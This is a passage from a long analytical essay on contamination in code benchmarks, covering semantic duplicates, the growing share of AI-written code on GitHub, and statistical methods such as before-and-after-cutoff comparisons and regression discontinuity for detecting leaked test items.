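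There are several reasons not to apply this figure directly to code benchmarks. The rate came from MBPP, but the experiment used mysteries, for which the researchers had found no natural duplicates. Each mystery in the exposed half had four duplicates, so duplicates made up 5% of the training examples. Olmo 3 showed no gain on the other half after five passes, and part of the later gap appeared because the comparison model got worse. The researchers did not train any model on duplicates of Codeforces problems, so their results show that semantic duplicates can raise scores, but not by how much on programming contests.

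### Would fresh contest problems have duplicates too?

Spiesberger and colleagues don't report the dates of the Codeforces problems behind the 76% figure, but their examples show that at least some were older than Olmo 3's training data. In one problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and Alice must always choose a tastier cake than any she has eaten. The matching training text has the same characters, rules and limits of 500 test cases and 5,000 cakes, so someone must have adapted it from the original after the contest. The 76% figure would be alarming for a benchmark such as LiveCodeBench if the problems were newer than the training data.

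About a quarter of the Codeforces pairs were near-verbatim or reworded copies, and almost all of those would disappear if the benchmark problems were really written after the cutoff. But the 63% of pairs in which a different problem has the same algorithm could remain, because the other problem may be older. In one example, the benchmark problem asks how many pairs in a list have a product of values that is divisible by the product of their positions. The training text asks the same question about a character called Chef, with a more general kind of list, and its wording doesn't show which problem came first.

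Subtracting a quarter from 76% doesn't give the share of fresh problems that have a duplicate. A problem counts if it has even one duplicate of any type, and many problems with a reworded copy may also have an older related problem. Repeating the search with contest problems published after Olmo 3's training data ended could measure the share. I expect it to be lower than 76% but well above zero, particularly for easy problems, since contest organisers have a limited supply of simple ideas.

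### When overlap is ordinary knowledge

Human programmers and models all rely on things they have seen before, so a benchmark can't require every idea in a solution to be new. Di and colleagues grade the overlap between tasks. Two tasks are functionally identical if their solutions are interchangeable, as when both ask for the largest number in a list. They are nearly identical if one has a small addition, such as also asking for the number's position. They share logic if the goals differ but the core method is the same.

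They also exclude trivial tasks, such as adding up a list, even when the match is perfect. These exercises appear in so many tutorials that finding one in both a benchmark and a training set is weak evidence of leakage. This step removed 18.61% of the pairs their method had flagged. A language model classifies tasks as trivial, so the contamination rate depends partly on its classifications.

Short programs can also match by coincidence. For example, one MBPP item asks whether all the numbers in a list are different, and the usual Python solution compares the list's length before and after removing repeats. Riddell and colleagues found a nearly identical function in The Stack that checks a property of a graph. Its author probably had no connection with MBPP and was using a standard idiom.

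An MBPP item about strings of 0s and 1s is harder to classify. It asks for the greatest amount by which the 0s outnumber the 1s in any stretch of the string. Spiesberger and colleagues matched it with a training text about finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The well-known solution to that second problem, Kadane's algorithm, also solves the first if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but a model that knows the algorithm still has to find that conversion. Under the definition of contamination used here, what the model learns from the text is better described as ordinary knowledge, because the text contains neither the item nor a restatement of it. The rewritten cake problem is contamination because it is the same problem with the same limits.

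The purpose of the test also matters. A company choosing a coding assistant may not care whether the model learned a standard algorithm from a textbook or worked it out, as long as it uses the algorithm correctly. But a researcher testing whether models can solve unfamiliar problems needs items whose central idea is rare as well as recent.

Builders can catch some old code before it enters a benchmark by searching for each task's reference solution in The Stack v2, which contains code collected up to September 2023. If the solution to a 2026 task is already there, it is not new. The builder can then check whether the match is a common idiom or a copy of the specific fix, and drop the task if it is a copy. Finding no match is weaker evidence that the solution is new, because the collection doesn't include blogs, forums or later code.

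## What changes when AI models write much of the new code?

A model can easily reproduce a new bug fix if another model wrote it. AI companies train their models on much of the same public code, so the models tend to choose similar names and structures. Suppose a coding agent fixes a crash in May 2026 by adding a function called `normalize_path`. Another model with a January cutoff has never seen the fix, but it may well pick the same name and write much the same code.

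This isn't contamination as defined here, because neither the fix nor an equivalent was in the second model's training data. The exception is a fix that the agent reproduced from memory, because that code is older than its date suggests. Using later items doesn't solve the problem of AI-written code and may make it worse, since AI writes a growing share of the code programmers publish.

AI-written code can still distort a score. RepoBench scores a model by comparing the text of the line it writes with the original, so a model scores higher if the original came from a model with a similar coding style. Scores on bug-fix tasks can be distorted in the same way if the tests require a particular function name, because a model is more likely to produce a name written by another model than one written by a person.

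AI-written fixes may also change how hard the tasks are. If an agent wrote the merged fix, at least one AI system was able to solve the issue, perhaps with some human help. The issues that people fixed themselves probably include some that agents tried and failed to fix. As agents fix more bugs, a benchmark built from merged fixes may get easier, and scores would rise even if the models stayed the same.

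A company whose programmers already use AI may want a test that includes AI-written code, because its next model will have to work on such code. But the company would still have trouble comparing this year's scores with last year's.

### Scores on code from 2018 to 2023

Cao, Zhang and Cheung (2024), in *Concerned with Data Contamination?*, reported early evidence that models can do better on newer code. They sampled 384 Python functions from each year from 2018 to 2023, removed the last statement of each function, and had eight models write it. A model usually had to match the missing statement exactly, but for a print statement it only had to predict that something would be printed. The researchers then added a sample from after October 2023, later than every model's cutoff. The table gives the pass rates in per cent.

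| Model | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | After October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 30.7 | 30.5 | 30.2 | 29.4 | 27.3 | 34.1 | 33.9 |
| StarChat | 37.2 | 34.4 | 35.7 | 38.5 | 32.6 | 39.3 | 41.9 |
| WizardCoder | 38.5 | 34.9 | 38.5 | 40.4 | 34.1 | 40.6 | 43.8 |
| CodeLlama | 37.0 | 37.2 | 37.0 | 38.5 | 33.6 | 38.0 | 43.2 |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 41.4 | 40.9 | 44.0 | 44.3 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 46.4 |
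| ChatGLM2 | 22.7 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 21.4 | 22.1 | 22.7 | 27.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3 | 30.2 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 28.1 | 34.1 | 37.5 |
| GitHub Copilot | 48.4 | 49.0 | 48.7 | 53.4 | 44.8 | 50.5 | 56.0 |

StarCoder's pass rate rose from 27.3% on code from 2022 to 34.1% on code from 2023, even though its training data ended in March 2022 and contamination should have helped it on the older code. Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, scored 44.8% on code from 2022, 50.5% on code from 2023 and 56.0% on code from after October 2023.

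Cao and colleagues concluded that recent code may not be an ideal defence against contamination. They suggested that AI assistants had written much of the new code, citing a June 2022 GitHub report that Copilot was writing nearly 40% of the code in popular languages such as Python.

### Did AI assistants write the easier code?

The rise is less consistent than the researchers describe. They say every model did better on the 2023 code than on any earlier code, but CodeLlama, Phind-CodeLlama, ChatGLM2 and Copilot each did better on code from at least one earlier year. The result for code from after October 2023 is more consistent. Seven models had their best score on it, and StarCoder was only 0.2 points below its best.

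The 2022 sample also seems to have been unusually hard. Seven of the eight models did worse on it than on the 2021 sample, including Copilot, whose training data ran to April 2023. Comparing with 2022 therefore exaggerates the rise. Measured against its 30.2% average on code from 2018 to 2021, StarCoder gained about 4 points in 2023 rather than 7. Copilot averaged 49.9% on the same code, and by that measure it barely gained in 2023 and gained about 6 points after October.

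Differences of this size could be partly due to chance, since each yearly score has a margin of error of about five points. Eight models moving together is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because they all completed the same functions and an easy sample would have raised all their scores.

The source of the code also changed. Functions from before April 2022 came from The Stack v2, which includes all kinds of public repositories, while later ones came from newly created repositories with more than 50 stars. Popular projects may have clearer names and more conventional code, which would make the missing line easier to guess. By two standard measures, the 2023 functions were slightly more complex than the older ones, but those measures describe the whole function. The models only had to write the last line, which may be as simple as `return result` even in a complicated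 function.

Popularity doesn't fully explain the scores either. Most scores fell in 2022, even though the source of the code changed in April that year. But the 2022 sample mixes code from both sources, so it is a poor test of this explanation.

The best evidence for the AI explanation is that the 2023 code was more predictable to StarCoder than code from any other group, with a mean perplexity of 3.37. Cao and colleagues argue that human copying can't explain this because programmers have always copied code, and the scores for 2018 to 2021 show no similar drop. But code from popular repositories could also be more predictable, whoever wrote it.

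A later study suggests that AI wrote less of the code than Cao and colleagues assumed. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to 80 million GitHub commits. They estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of functions from US contributors by December 2024, up from none in 2020. The share was lower in the other five countries they studied, ranging from 11.7% in China to 24.3% in Germany. The worldwide share in 2023 was therefore probably well below 40%.

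If AI wrote a share *s* of the new functions, and a model completes those *d* percentage points more often than human-written ones, its overall score rises by *s* × *d*. If *s* was 20%, *d* would have to be 34 points to explain StarCoder's rise of 6.8 points from 2022 to 2023, with the model completing about 61% of the AI-written functions and 27% of the others. Copilot would have to complete every AI-written function to explain its rise of 11.2 points from 2022 to the last sample. Measured from the 2018 to 2021 averages, *d* would have to be about 20 points for StarCoder in 2023 and 31 points for Copilot after October, which are large but possible differences.

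AI-written code may therefore explain part of the rise, but probably not all of it. Cao and colleagues didn't check who wrote each function. A better test would compare scores on AI-written and human-written functions from the same year and similar repositories.

### How much new public code AI writes

Most measurements from 2026 count visible signs of AI use, such as an agent's account name or a commit message that names an AI tool as co-author. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports figures from GitHub, whose activity totals generally include private repositories. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) samples the latest public pull requests. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects, and *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers mostly small Java projects.

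Two other analyses count commits. AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) covers all public commits, and *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) covers 5,682 repositories behind the most widely used software packages.

| Source | What it counts | Share with signs of AI | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes | Pull requests on GitHub that began with an agent's draft | 17%, rising to over 40% | March to September 2026 |
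| Amplifying | The 1,990 latest public pull requests | 17.8% | 1 December 2026 |
| *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* | Pull requests in open-source AI projects | 17% | By mid-2026 |
| *Testing with Coding Agents* | Pull requests in 391 Java repositories | 16% | Mostly from mid-2025 |
| AI Focus | All public commits | About 5% | March 2026 |
| *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* | Commits behind widely used packages | 0.48%, rising to 5.32% | August 2025 to July 2026 |

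These figures are minimums, because programmers can use AI without leaving a sign of it. They also measure different things. GitHub's 40% counts first drafts, which people may rewrite, but agents also seem to make most of the later changes. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that in merged bug fixes opened by agents, the agents wrote an average of 87.4% of the commits added before the merge.

Bug-fixing benchmarks tend to use established projects, so the figure for widely used packages is probably the closest guide. For packages in Python's main registry, the share was only 2.57% over the whole year. However, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Much?* that a large proportion of agent-assisted commits are bug fixes and new features, so the share among bug fixes may be higher.

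SWE-rebench's latest dated batch has 110 tasks from March to May 2026. If AI wrote 5% of the fixes, that would be about six tasks, and at GitHub's March figure of 17%, it would be about 19. If a model solved those tasks 20 percentage points more often than the rest, its overall score would be between 1 and 3.4 points higher, which is less than the standard error of nearly 5 points for 110 tasks. At the September share of 40%, the same advantage would add 8 points, enough to change leaderboard rankings.

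### Do models do better on code from their own family?

AI-written code could also favour some models over others, particularly those from the company whose model wrote it. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,800 code-completion tasks in six programming languages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote about a third of the tasks. The researchers then tested nine newer models, six of them from the same three companies.

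The researchers used a logistic regression to estimate how each factor changed the odds of passing. It controlled for the tested model, the model family that wrote the task, the programming language, the type of task and the length of the answer. Being from the same family as the task's author had only a small effect on a model's odds of passing, and it was not statistically significant. They also ranked the nine models separately on each author's tasks, and the correlation between any two rankings was at least 0.91.

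This is good evidence against a large family advantage, but a small one could remain. Two rankings of nine models would still have a correlation of 0.93 if four pairs of neighbouring models swapped places. DevBench's design may have reduced the advantage. Hidden checks grade what the code does rather than how it looks, and human reviewers rejected tasks whose solutions seemed too much like textbook examples. The tested models were also newer than the ones that wrote the tasks, so no model was tested on its own code.

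DevBench has no human-written tasks for comparison, so it can't detect an advantage that all models share on AI-written code. Kumarappan and colleagues acknowledge that using several models to write the tasks doesn't remove this risk, since modern models share much of their training data. Their result therefore doesn't contradict Cao and colleagues' explanation, which requires AI-written code to be easier for models in general.

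A family advantage would also matter more in a live benchmark than in DevBench, which balances its three authors. Amplifying attributes 83% of visible agent output on public GitHub to Claude Code. That share is uncertain because the index counts commits for some agents and pull requests for others. But if most AI-written fixes in a benchmark come from Claude models, even a small family advantage would consistently favour Anthropic's models.

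### Could benchmarks leave AI-written fixes out?

The selection rules described earlier for SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live don't depend on who wrote the fix, and neither do the rules for SWE-bench Verified listed in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026). AI-written fixes can therefore enter these benchmarks. SWE-bench-Live's original Python tasks end in April 2025, before agents became common, so this mainly affects newer collections.

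Builders could exclude fixes that declare AI use. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) identified more than 300,000 commits attributed to AI tools in 6,299 repositories, so this is practical on a large scale. But a filter that only looks for agents' own accounts would miss most of these fixes. Copilot and Devin use such accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the developer's account (*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, 2026). In the widely used packages, 5.32% of commits in July 2026 declared AI use, but only 0.41% came from agents' own accounts, so the filter would have caught about one declared commit in thirteen.

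Undeclared AI use is much harder to find. *Who Finishes the Job?* found signs of agents in an average of 0.8% of the commits in bug fixes opened by people, while Daniotti and colleagues attributed 30% of US Python functions to AI. The two studies cover different code, but AI help that leaves no trace, such as automatic completion in an editor, probably explains much of the gap.

Detectors that try to recognise AI-written code from its style can be badly wrong. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) ran detectors on Go-github, a library for working with GitHub. The detectors flagged 82% of its code as AI-written in 2021, when few programmers used AI, and 70% in 2025. A benchmark that relied on such detectors would discard a lot of human-written code.

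Even a filter that perfectly removed AI-written fixes would change what the benchmark measures. If agents fix the easier bugs, the remaining tasks would be harder, and they would get harder each year as agents improve. Labelling AI-written fixes and reporting scores with and without them would be better. Nebius already attaches information about possible problems, such as unreliable tests, to each task in its newer collection, and it could also record whether a fix was declared as AI-written. Comparing scores on labelled and unlabelled tasks from the same months would give a rough estimate of how much easier the tasks with AI-written fixes are, although some unlabelled fixes would be AI-written too.

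## Can scores before and after the cutoff reveal contamination?

When researchers can't inspect a model's training data, they can compare its scores on test items from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the older items, it may have seen some of them, or their solutions, in training. The comparison needs only dated items and a cutoff, so researchers can use it with any benchmark that keeps adding items. But scores can also fall because newer items are harder, and a contaminated model's scores don't always fall after the cutoff.

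### Codeforces and Project Euler

In March 2023 the software engineer Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021, but none out of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison on a much larger scale in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*. They gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and puzzles from Project Euler, a site whose math problems usually have a single number as the answer. Both models had a training cutoff of September 2021.

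The pass rate is the share of a problem's tests that the model's program passes, so it gives partial credit. On Codeforces, GPT-4's pass rate was 37% for problems from before the cutoff and 16% for later ones. GPT-3.5's fell from 27% to 13%.

To see whether copies on the web could explain this, the researchers counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories that mentioned the site. They then estimated how the pass rate depended on difficulty and number of mentions, separately for problems from before and after the cutoff. Among older Codeforces problems, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of mentions was associated with a 4.5% rise in GPT-4's odds of passing a test. This effect is small, about one percentage point at a pass rate of 37%. Newer problems showed no such link. In an earlier version of the paper, *Data Contamination Through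 the Lens of Time* (2023), the odds ratio for GPT-4 on Codeforces' hidden tests is 1.045 before the cutoff and 0.997 after it, where 1 means no effect.

This is better evidence of contamination than the fall in pass rates. If people simply copied easier problems more often, the number of mentions should also predict success on newer problems. However, people had had less time to copy the newer problems, which makes a link harder to detect.

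The link between mentions and success was much stronger on Project Euler, where GPT-4's odds of solving a problem rose 47.8% for each unit. The models had to state the final answer without writing a program, so memory is a natural explanation for their successes. No model solved any of the 73 problems from after the cutoff, so the absence of a link among those problems means little.

Other checks gave weaker evidence of memorisation. Roberts and colleagues gave the models a problem's number and asked for its title. The models were no better at naming problems with more GitHub mentions. When asked for the topic labels that Codeforces attaches to a problem, the models did worse on problems with more mentions. The researchers suggest that people rarely copy these labels along with the problem.

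### Were the newer problems harder?

Roberts and colleagues found no significant change in the difficulty ratings or topics of the Codeforces problems after the cutoff. But their test statistic for difficulty, 0.073, appears to have been calculated from the share of problems in each quarter of the difficulty scale rather than the number. Almost any difference would be insignificant in a test on shares. They had at least 500 newer problems, and with 500 the same difference would give a statistic of about 36, above the 7.8 needed for significance.

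A shift of that size would change the share of problems in each quarter of the scale by about seven percentage points. A shift this small probably can't explain the whole fall from 37% to 16%, but harder problems may explain some of it.

The newer problems also had longer inputs, a difference that the ratings might not capture. The median length rose from 18 to 38 characters for the public examples and from 21 to 27 for the hidden tests. This may be why the models unexpectedly did better on the hidden tests than on the public examples after the cutoff.

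### The drops in LiveCodeBench

Jain and colleagues found that models scored lower on LeetCode problems released after a certain date, which differed between models. The drop came after August 2023 for a DeepSeek coding model and after October or November for GPT-4o (the paper gives both months). Mistral's coding model, Codestral, solved 36.5% of the problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

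The DeepSeek model before post-training had the most extreme drop, from about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 to about zero on those from September. If exposure to the earlier problems caused the drop, it must have happened in pretraining. DeepSeek's researchers had also noticed higher scores on the July and August contests and acknowledged that contamination was possible.

The different dates make a general rise in difficulty less likely, because harder contests should have lowered every model's score at once. The scores of GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large did not change significantly over the months. But each two-month window contained only about 40 LeetCode problems. For a model that solves half of them, the difference between its scores in two windows has a standard error of about 11 points, so only the largest drops are convincing on their own.

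The drops occurred mainly on LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder stayed fairly stable. One possible reason is that solutions to LeetCode problems are more common in training data, since many people use the site to practise for job interviews. Another is that the two sites' problems changed in different ways. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

### Why a gap is ambiguous

At least three things can produce a gap between scores on older and newer items.

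First, the difficulty of the problems can change over time. Zhang and Stadie note that later LiveCodeBench contests are harder, so a model that had seen none of the problems would still tend to do worse on the newer ones. Bug fixes can also become harder or easier as coding agents take on more of them.

Another possible cause is what Zhang and Stadie call recency, legitimate knowledge that depends on how close an item is to the cutoff. If a model's cutoff is January 2026, its training data covers software libraries roughly as they were that month. A bug reported in February involves nearly the same code, while one reported in November may involve functions that weren't in the data. The model could do better on the February bug even if neither fix was in its training data.

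The remaining cause is leakage, their word for exposure to the answers, which corresponds to contamination here.

A gap between scores on earlier and later questions can be misleading. Researchers tested five recent models on forecasting questions that were settled at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff, so if those cutoff dates are right, no model could have memorised an answer. Yet four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions. When the researchers tested all five on questions from the same few months, the gaps nearly disappeared. The original gaps had depended mostly on how long a period each model's questions covered.

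### What the scores alone leave undecided

Zhang and Stadie prove that no number of test results can separate these causes without further information. They write the observed failure rate on older items as

observed failure rate = honest failure rate − inflation,

where the honest rate is how often the model would fail if it had never seen the answers. Researchers observe only the left-hand side. They can raise both terms on the right by the same amount and fit the data equally well.

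Suppose a model fails 40% of the items from before its cutoff and 55% of those from after it. The 15-point gap measures the effect of contamination only if the older and newer items would have been equally hard for the model without contamination. Many other combinations of contamination and difficulty could have produced the same two failure rates.

| Honest failure rate on older items | Inflation | What this implies about the newer items |
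|---|---|---|
| 40% | None | They were 15 points harder for the model |
| 55% | 15 points | They were equally hard |
| 70% | 30 points | They were 15 points easier |
| 100% | 60 points | They were 45 points easier, and every older item the model solved came from memory |

The inflation can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 60 points. The upper limit is 60 because the honest failure rate can't exceed 100%. The 55% doesn't narrow the range, since the proof allows the honest failure rate to change over time in any way. Testing ten times as many items would measure the 40% more precisely but wouldn't narrow the range either.

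The last row is far-fetched, because without contamination, a model that solves 45% of the newer problems would be very unlikely to fail every older one. But ruling that row out still requires an assumption about how the older and newer problems compare, because the scores don't show this.

The same reasoning applies when the score does not drop. If the model had failed 40% of the items in both periods, contamination could still have inflated its pre-cutoff score by anywhere from 0 to 60 points. The older items could have been harder, and contamination could have raised the score on them to match the score on the newer items.

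The proof assumes that exposure never lowers scores on average and that every item dated after the cutoff is uncontaminated. If the actual cutoff is later than the stated one, the newer items may be contaminated too, which would make the possible inflation even less certain.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

One remedy is to look only at items close to the cutoff. Difficulty and recency usually change gradually, while a model's exposure to new items should stop when its training data end. Zhang and Stadie therefore compare the failure rate just after the cutoff with the rate just before it, a method economists call regression discontinuity.

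In the example, suppose the failure rate on older items rises steadily from 36% to 44% as the cutoff approaches, averaging 40%. Just after the cutoff it is 51%, and it then rises to 59%, averaging 55%. The averages differ by 15 points, but the jump at the cutoff is only 7 points. The other 8 points come from a gradual trend on both sides of the cutoff, which doesn't require a sudden change in exposure to explain.

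A jump measures inflation only near the cutoff. People may publish solutions to a contest problem for years, so problems from long before the cutoff could be much more contaminated than those from the last few weeks before it. Zhang and Stadie also point out that recent text has had less time to enter the training data, which makes a jump smaller. A small jump is therefore weak evidence that the older problems are uncontaminated.

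To check the method, researchers trained two copies of a model on the same documents, but gave only one copy additional documents containing the answers to forecasting questions. That copy showed a jump of 0.052 on their scoring scale, compared with 0.012 for the other. But the true average benefit of seeing the answers was only 0.024. Part of the excess arose because learning the answers also made the model worse on later questions.

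On code, exposure to some problems might instead raise scores on others. In the MBPP experiment described earlier, training on half of the exercises also raised scores on the other half. If training on old contest problems helps equally with new ones, the shared gain cancels out, and the jump understates the total effect of contamination.

### Comparing with a clean model

The other remedy is to test a control, a second model that had no access to the answers. Its scores show how much the change in items affects an uncontaminated model.

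Suppose the control fails 50% of the older items and 60% of the newer ones. Its failure rate rises by 10 points without contamination, while the first model's rises by 15. The 5-point difference is the estimate of inflation. Correcting for it raises the first model's failure rate on the older items from 40% to 45%, which lowers its pass rate from 60% to 55%.

The control can be weaker than the model under examination, since only the changes in their scores matter. But the change in items must affect both models equally, which is hard to arrange. A control that is clean on all the items needs a cutoff before the oldest of them, so it is usually an older and weaker model. A model that solves only 2% of the older problems can drop by at most 2 points, not 10, so using it as the control would attribute at least 13 of the 15 points to contamination.

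Zhang and Stadie ran into this problem on LiveCodeBench. They used an early version of GPT-4 as the control, since it was clean on every problem, and estimated that GPT-4o's score was inflated by 14.5 to 16.8 points. But they rejected this estimate because the two models' scores were only weakly correlated over time (less than 0.4). They also projected GPT-4o's later results back into the earlier period, but the estimated inflation for one version varied from −10.5 to +17.2 points depending on the assumptions. They concluded that they could measure a jump near the cutoff, but couldn't correct GPT-4o's score on the older problems as a whole.

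### The jumps at two models' cutoffs

For that measurement, the researchers used a different kind of control, models whose cutoffs come after the newest problem. These models may have seen all the problems, but their exposure shouldn't change suddenly at GPT-4o's cutoff, so their scores can still show whether the problems became harder there. The researchers compared average scores in the 160 days before and after each possible cutoff, then subtracted the change in the controls' average.

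The table shows the results in percentage points. A positive number means that the model's advantage on older problems was larger than the controls'.

| Assumed cutoff | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | **+9.0** | +1.7 |
| April 2024 | −5.0 | **+9.5** |
| May 2024 | −4.8 | +6.9 |
| July 2024 | −5.6 | −1.4 |
| September 2024 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| December 2024 | −2.9 | +12.8 |

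The two figures in bold, +0.090 and +0.095 on the paper's scale, are the only statistically significant ones, and both are at the models' own cutoffs. Claude's larger figure for December 2024 is very imprecise because the 160 days run past the end of the data. Finding significant figures only at the models' own cutoffs is much better evidence of contamination than a simple drop in scores, since a general change in difficulty wouldn't line up with each model's cutoff.

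The result for GPT-4o is the more reliable of the two. It hardly changed when the researchers grouped problems by difficulty, while Claude's fell to 7.9 points, just short of significance. GPT-4o's jump stayed between 8.4 and 10 points with windows of 100 to 300 days on each side of the cutoff, although it was significant only with windows of at least 160 days.

One of the controls, DeepSeek-R1, may have been unsuitable. Zhang and Stadie say its cutoff came after the newest problems, which date from April 2025, but DeepSeek first released the model in January 2025. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2026) gives its cutoff as October 2023. If that is correct, a jump in DeepSeek-R1's own scores could have hidden part of GPT-4o's jump. The mistake would have made little difference, because GPT-4o's jump was 9.4 points with only Google's Gemini as the control.

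Newer models did not show the same pattern. GPT-5 Mini and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had jumps close to zero. A version of DeepSeek-V3 had significant jumps in April and May 2024, but not at its cutoff in July. GPT-5 had a significant jump of −11.9 points, which the researchers attribute to the controls' scores improving more than GPT-5's on the later problems, rather than to exposure making GPT-5 worse.

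That last result is a reason for caution about the whole method, because an unsuitable control produced a false effect larger than either jump counted as a detection. The results for GPT-4o and Claude are more credible because they appeared at the expected dates and in the expected direction, and because GPT-4o's persisted with a different control.

In the forecasting tests, the researchers found no significant leakage in five models once they compared the models with a suitable control. In a separate comparison, they found a jump for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff.

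### Rewritten problems without a drop

Contamination can also be present when scores don't drop after the cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini model rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems published between May 2023 and March 2024, keeping each problem's algorithmic solution the same. When they tested GPT-4o and GPT-4 on the rewritten problems, the clear drop after the cutoff disappeared.

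The models' training data hadn't changed, so a flat curve doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained on the originals. The model may only have stopped recognising them.

The experiment also gives some evidence that contamination caused the original drop. If the later problems had simply needed harder algorithms, the drop should have remained after rewriting, because rewriting didn't change the solutions. This evidence isn't conclusive, because rewriting may have made all the problems harder to understand, which would lower the scores on older problems and leave less room for a drop.

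Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast with questions based on scientific papers. They had o4-mini write 1,643 questions that required several steps of reasoning about results in mathematics and physics papers. Across eight models, accuracy averaged 2.2 percentage points higher for papers from after the cutoff. The researchers then removed words from the abstracts of some of the same papers and asked models to fill them in. Three of the newer models were 0.7 to 2.3 points less accurate on abstracts from after the cutoff, and three older models, tested on another collection of papers, were 3.5 to 5.3 points less accurate.

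They also examined Olmo 2, a model with public training data, using 40 papers known to be in that data. For each question, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the questions written by o4-mini. The model had trained on all 40 papers, but the new wording made their influence much harder to find. The percentages are rough because there were only 40 papers, though the difference is large.

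A simple model from Zhang and Stadie helps to explain this. Suppose a model recalls a memorised solution with probability *w* and otherwise attempts the problem honestly, with a success rate of *p*₀. Its overall success rate is

*p* = *w* + (1 − *w*)*p*₀,

so contamination raises its score by *w*(1 − *p*₀). If *p*₀ is 45% and *w* is 20%, the gain is 11 points. If rewriting the problem reduces *w* to 2%, the gain is only about 1 point, which would be invisible in a graph of monthly scores. Whether rewriting is a dependable defence is a separate question, but it can clearly hide the signal that a before-and-after comparison looks for.

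As on SWE-bench Verified, strong models have less room to gain from recall. The same 20% chance of recall adds only 2 points to the score of a model that would solve 90% of the problems without it.

### Smooth curves on InteractBench

In *InteractBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models for a drop in scores. Their benchmark has 322 problems in which a program must find hidden information by sending a limited number of queries to a judging program. For six model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, they plotted the average score on all problems released in or after each year. The scores changed gradually, without what Li and colleagues call a "cliff".

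Even the best model solved only about 55% of the problems, so high scores can't explain the smooth curves. But the test isn't designed to detect a drop at a model's cutoff. It uses the same calendar years for every model, so a mid-year cutoff falls between two points on the graph.

Each point also averages all problems from a given year onwards. Suppose there are 30 problems a year from 2016 to 2025, and a model solves 50% of those published before 2025 but only 30% of the 2025 ones. Its average would be 48% from 2016 onwards, 45% from 2022, 43% from 2023, 40% from 2024 and 30% from 2025. The sudden fall of 20 percentage points would look like a decline over several years, and only the 2025 average would show its full size. If a model's cutoff is later than the newest problem, there would be no drop at the cutoff to detect, however many of the problems it had memorised.

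The curves are therefore evidence against a very large effect concentrated around one year, but they can't show whether the models had seen the problems. A better test would align each model's results to its own cutoff and compare equal periods before and after it.

### What each pattern supports

Even a well-designed comparison needs many items. Zhang and Stadie treat 2.8 standard errors as the smallest effect that a test can reliably detect. By that standard, an evaluator would need about 465 items on each side of the cutoff to detect a 9-point jump in a pass rate of about 60%, and more if a control adds noise. At 50 new tasks a month, close to SWE-rebench's recent rate, that would take more than nine months of tasks on each side, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

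With enough items, the main patterns support different conclusions.

| Pattern | Reasonable conclusion | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are lower after the cutoff | The older items may be contaminated, so an evaluator should report the newer ones separately | How much of the gap comes from difficulty or recency |
| Online copies predict success only before the cutoff | The model probably learned from some of those copies | How far this raised the overall score |
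| Scores drop at the model's own cutoff, but a suitable control's don't | Contamination probably raised scores on items near the cutoff | The inflation on much older items |
| Rewriting the items removes the drop | The original wording probably helped the model | Whether the rewritten items are clean |
| Scores are level or higher after the cutoff | The test found no large net drop | Whether the model had seen the older items |

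The last row matters most for a benchmark whose builders call it contamination-free. A level curve could mean that the older items are clean, that easier later items made up for the lost benefit of contamination, or that the cutoff is wrong and the model had seen items from both periods. An evaluator who wants to call the newer items clean therefore needs evidence about the training data or the origin of the items.

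## What does it cost to keep such a benchmark current?

To stay ahead of new models, a benchmark's builders must keep finding tasks, checking them and running models on them. Software now does most of the finding for a few cents per task. Checking is harder to automate. A few months of bug fixes also contain too few usable tasks to separate models of similar ability, however much the builders spend on runs.

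### Finding tasks

Badertdinov and colleagues began with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues. Their filters left roughly 153,400 candidates. About six in seven of these dropped out when the pipeline tried to install the project and run its tests, leaving 21,336 valid tasks. The researchers got a working setup for at least one task in only 31% of the repositories.

Trying more installation recipes per task helped a little. In a trial on 18 SWE-bench tasks, one recipe per task was enough for six tasks, three for eight, and ten for nine. An interactive agent succeeded on eight in one try but needed much more computing power, so the team used recipes for its first release. By 2026, the team had switched to an interactive agent.

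| Benchmark or pipeline | Starting point | Valid tasks | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | About 90,000 pull requests | 2,294 | 2.5% |
| SWE-rebench | About 450,000 pull requests linked to issues | 21,336 | 4.7% |
| SWE-Factory | 671 selected issues | 269 | 40.1% |

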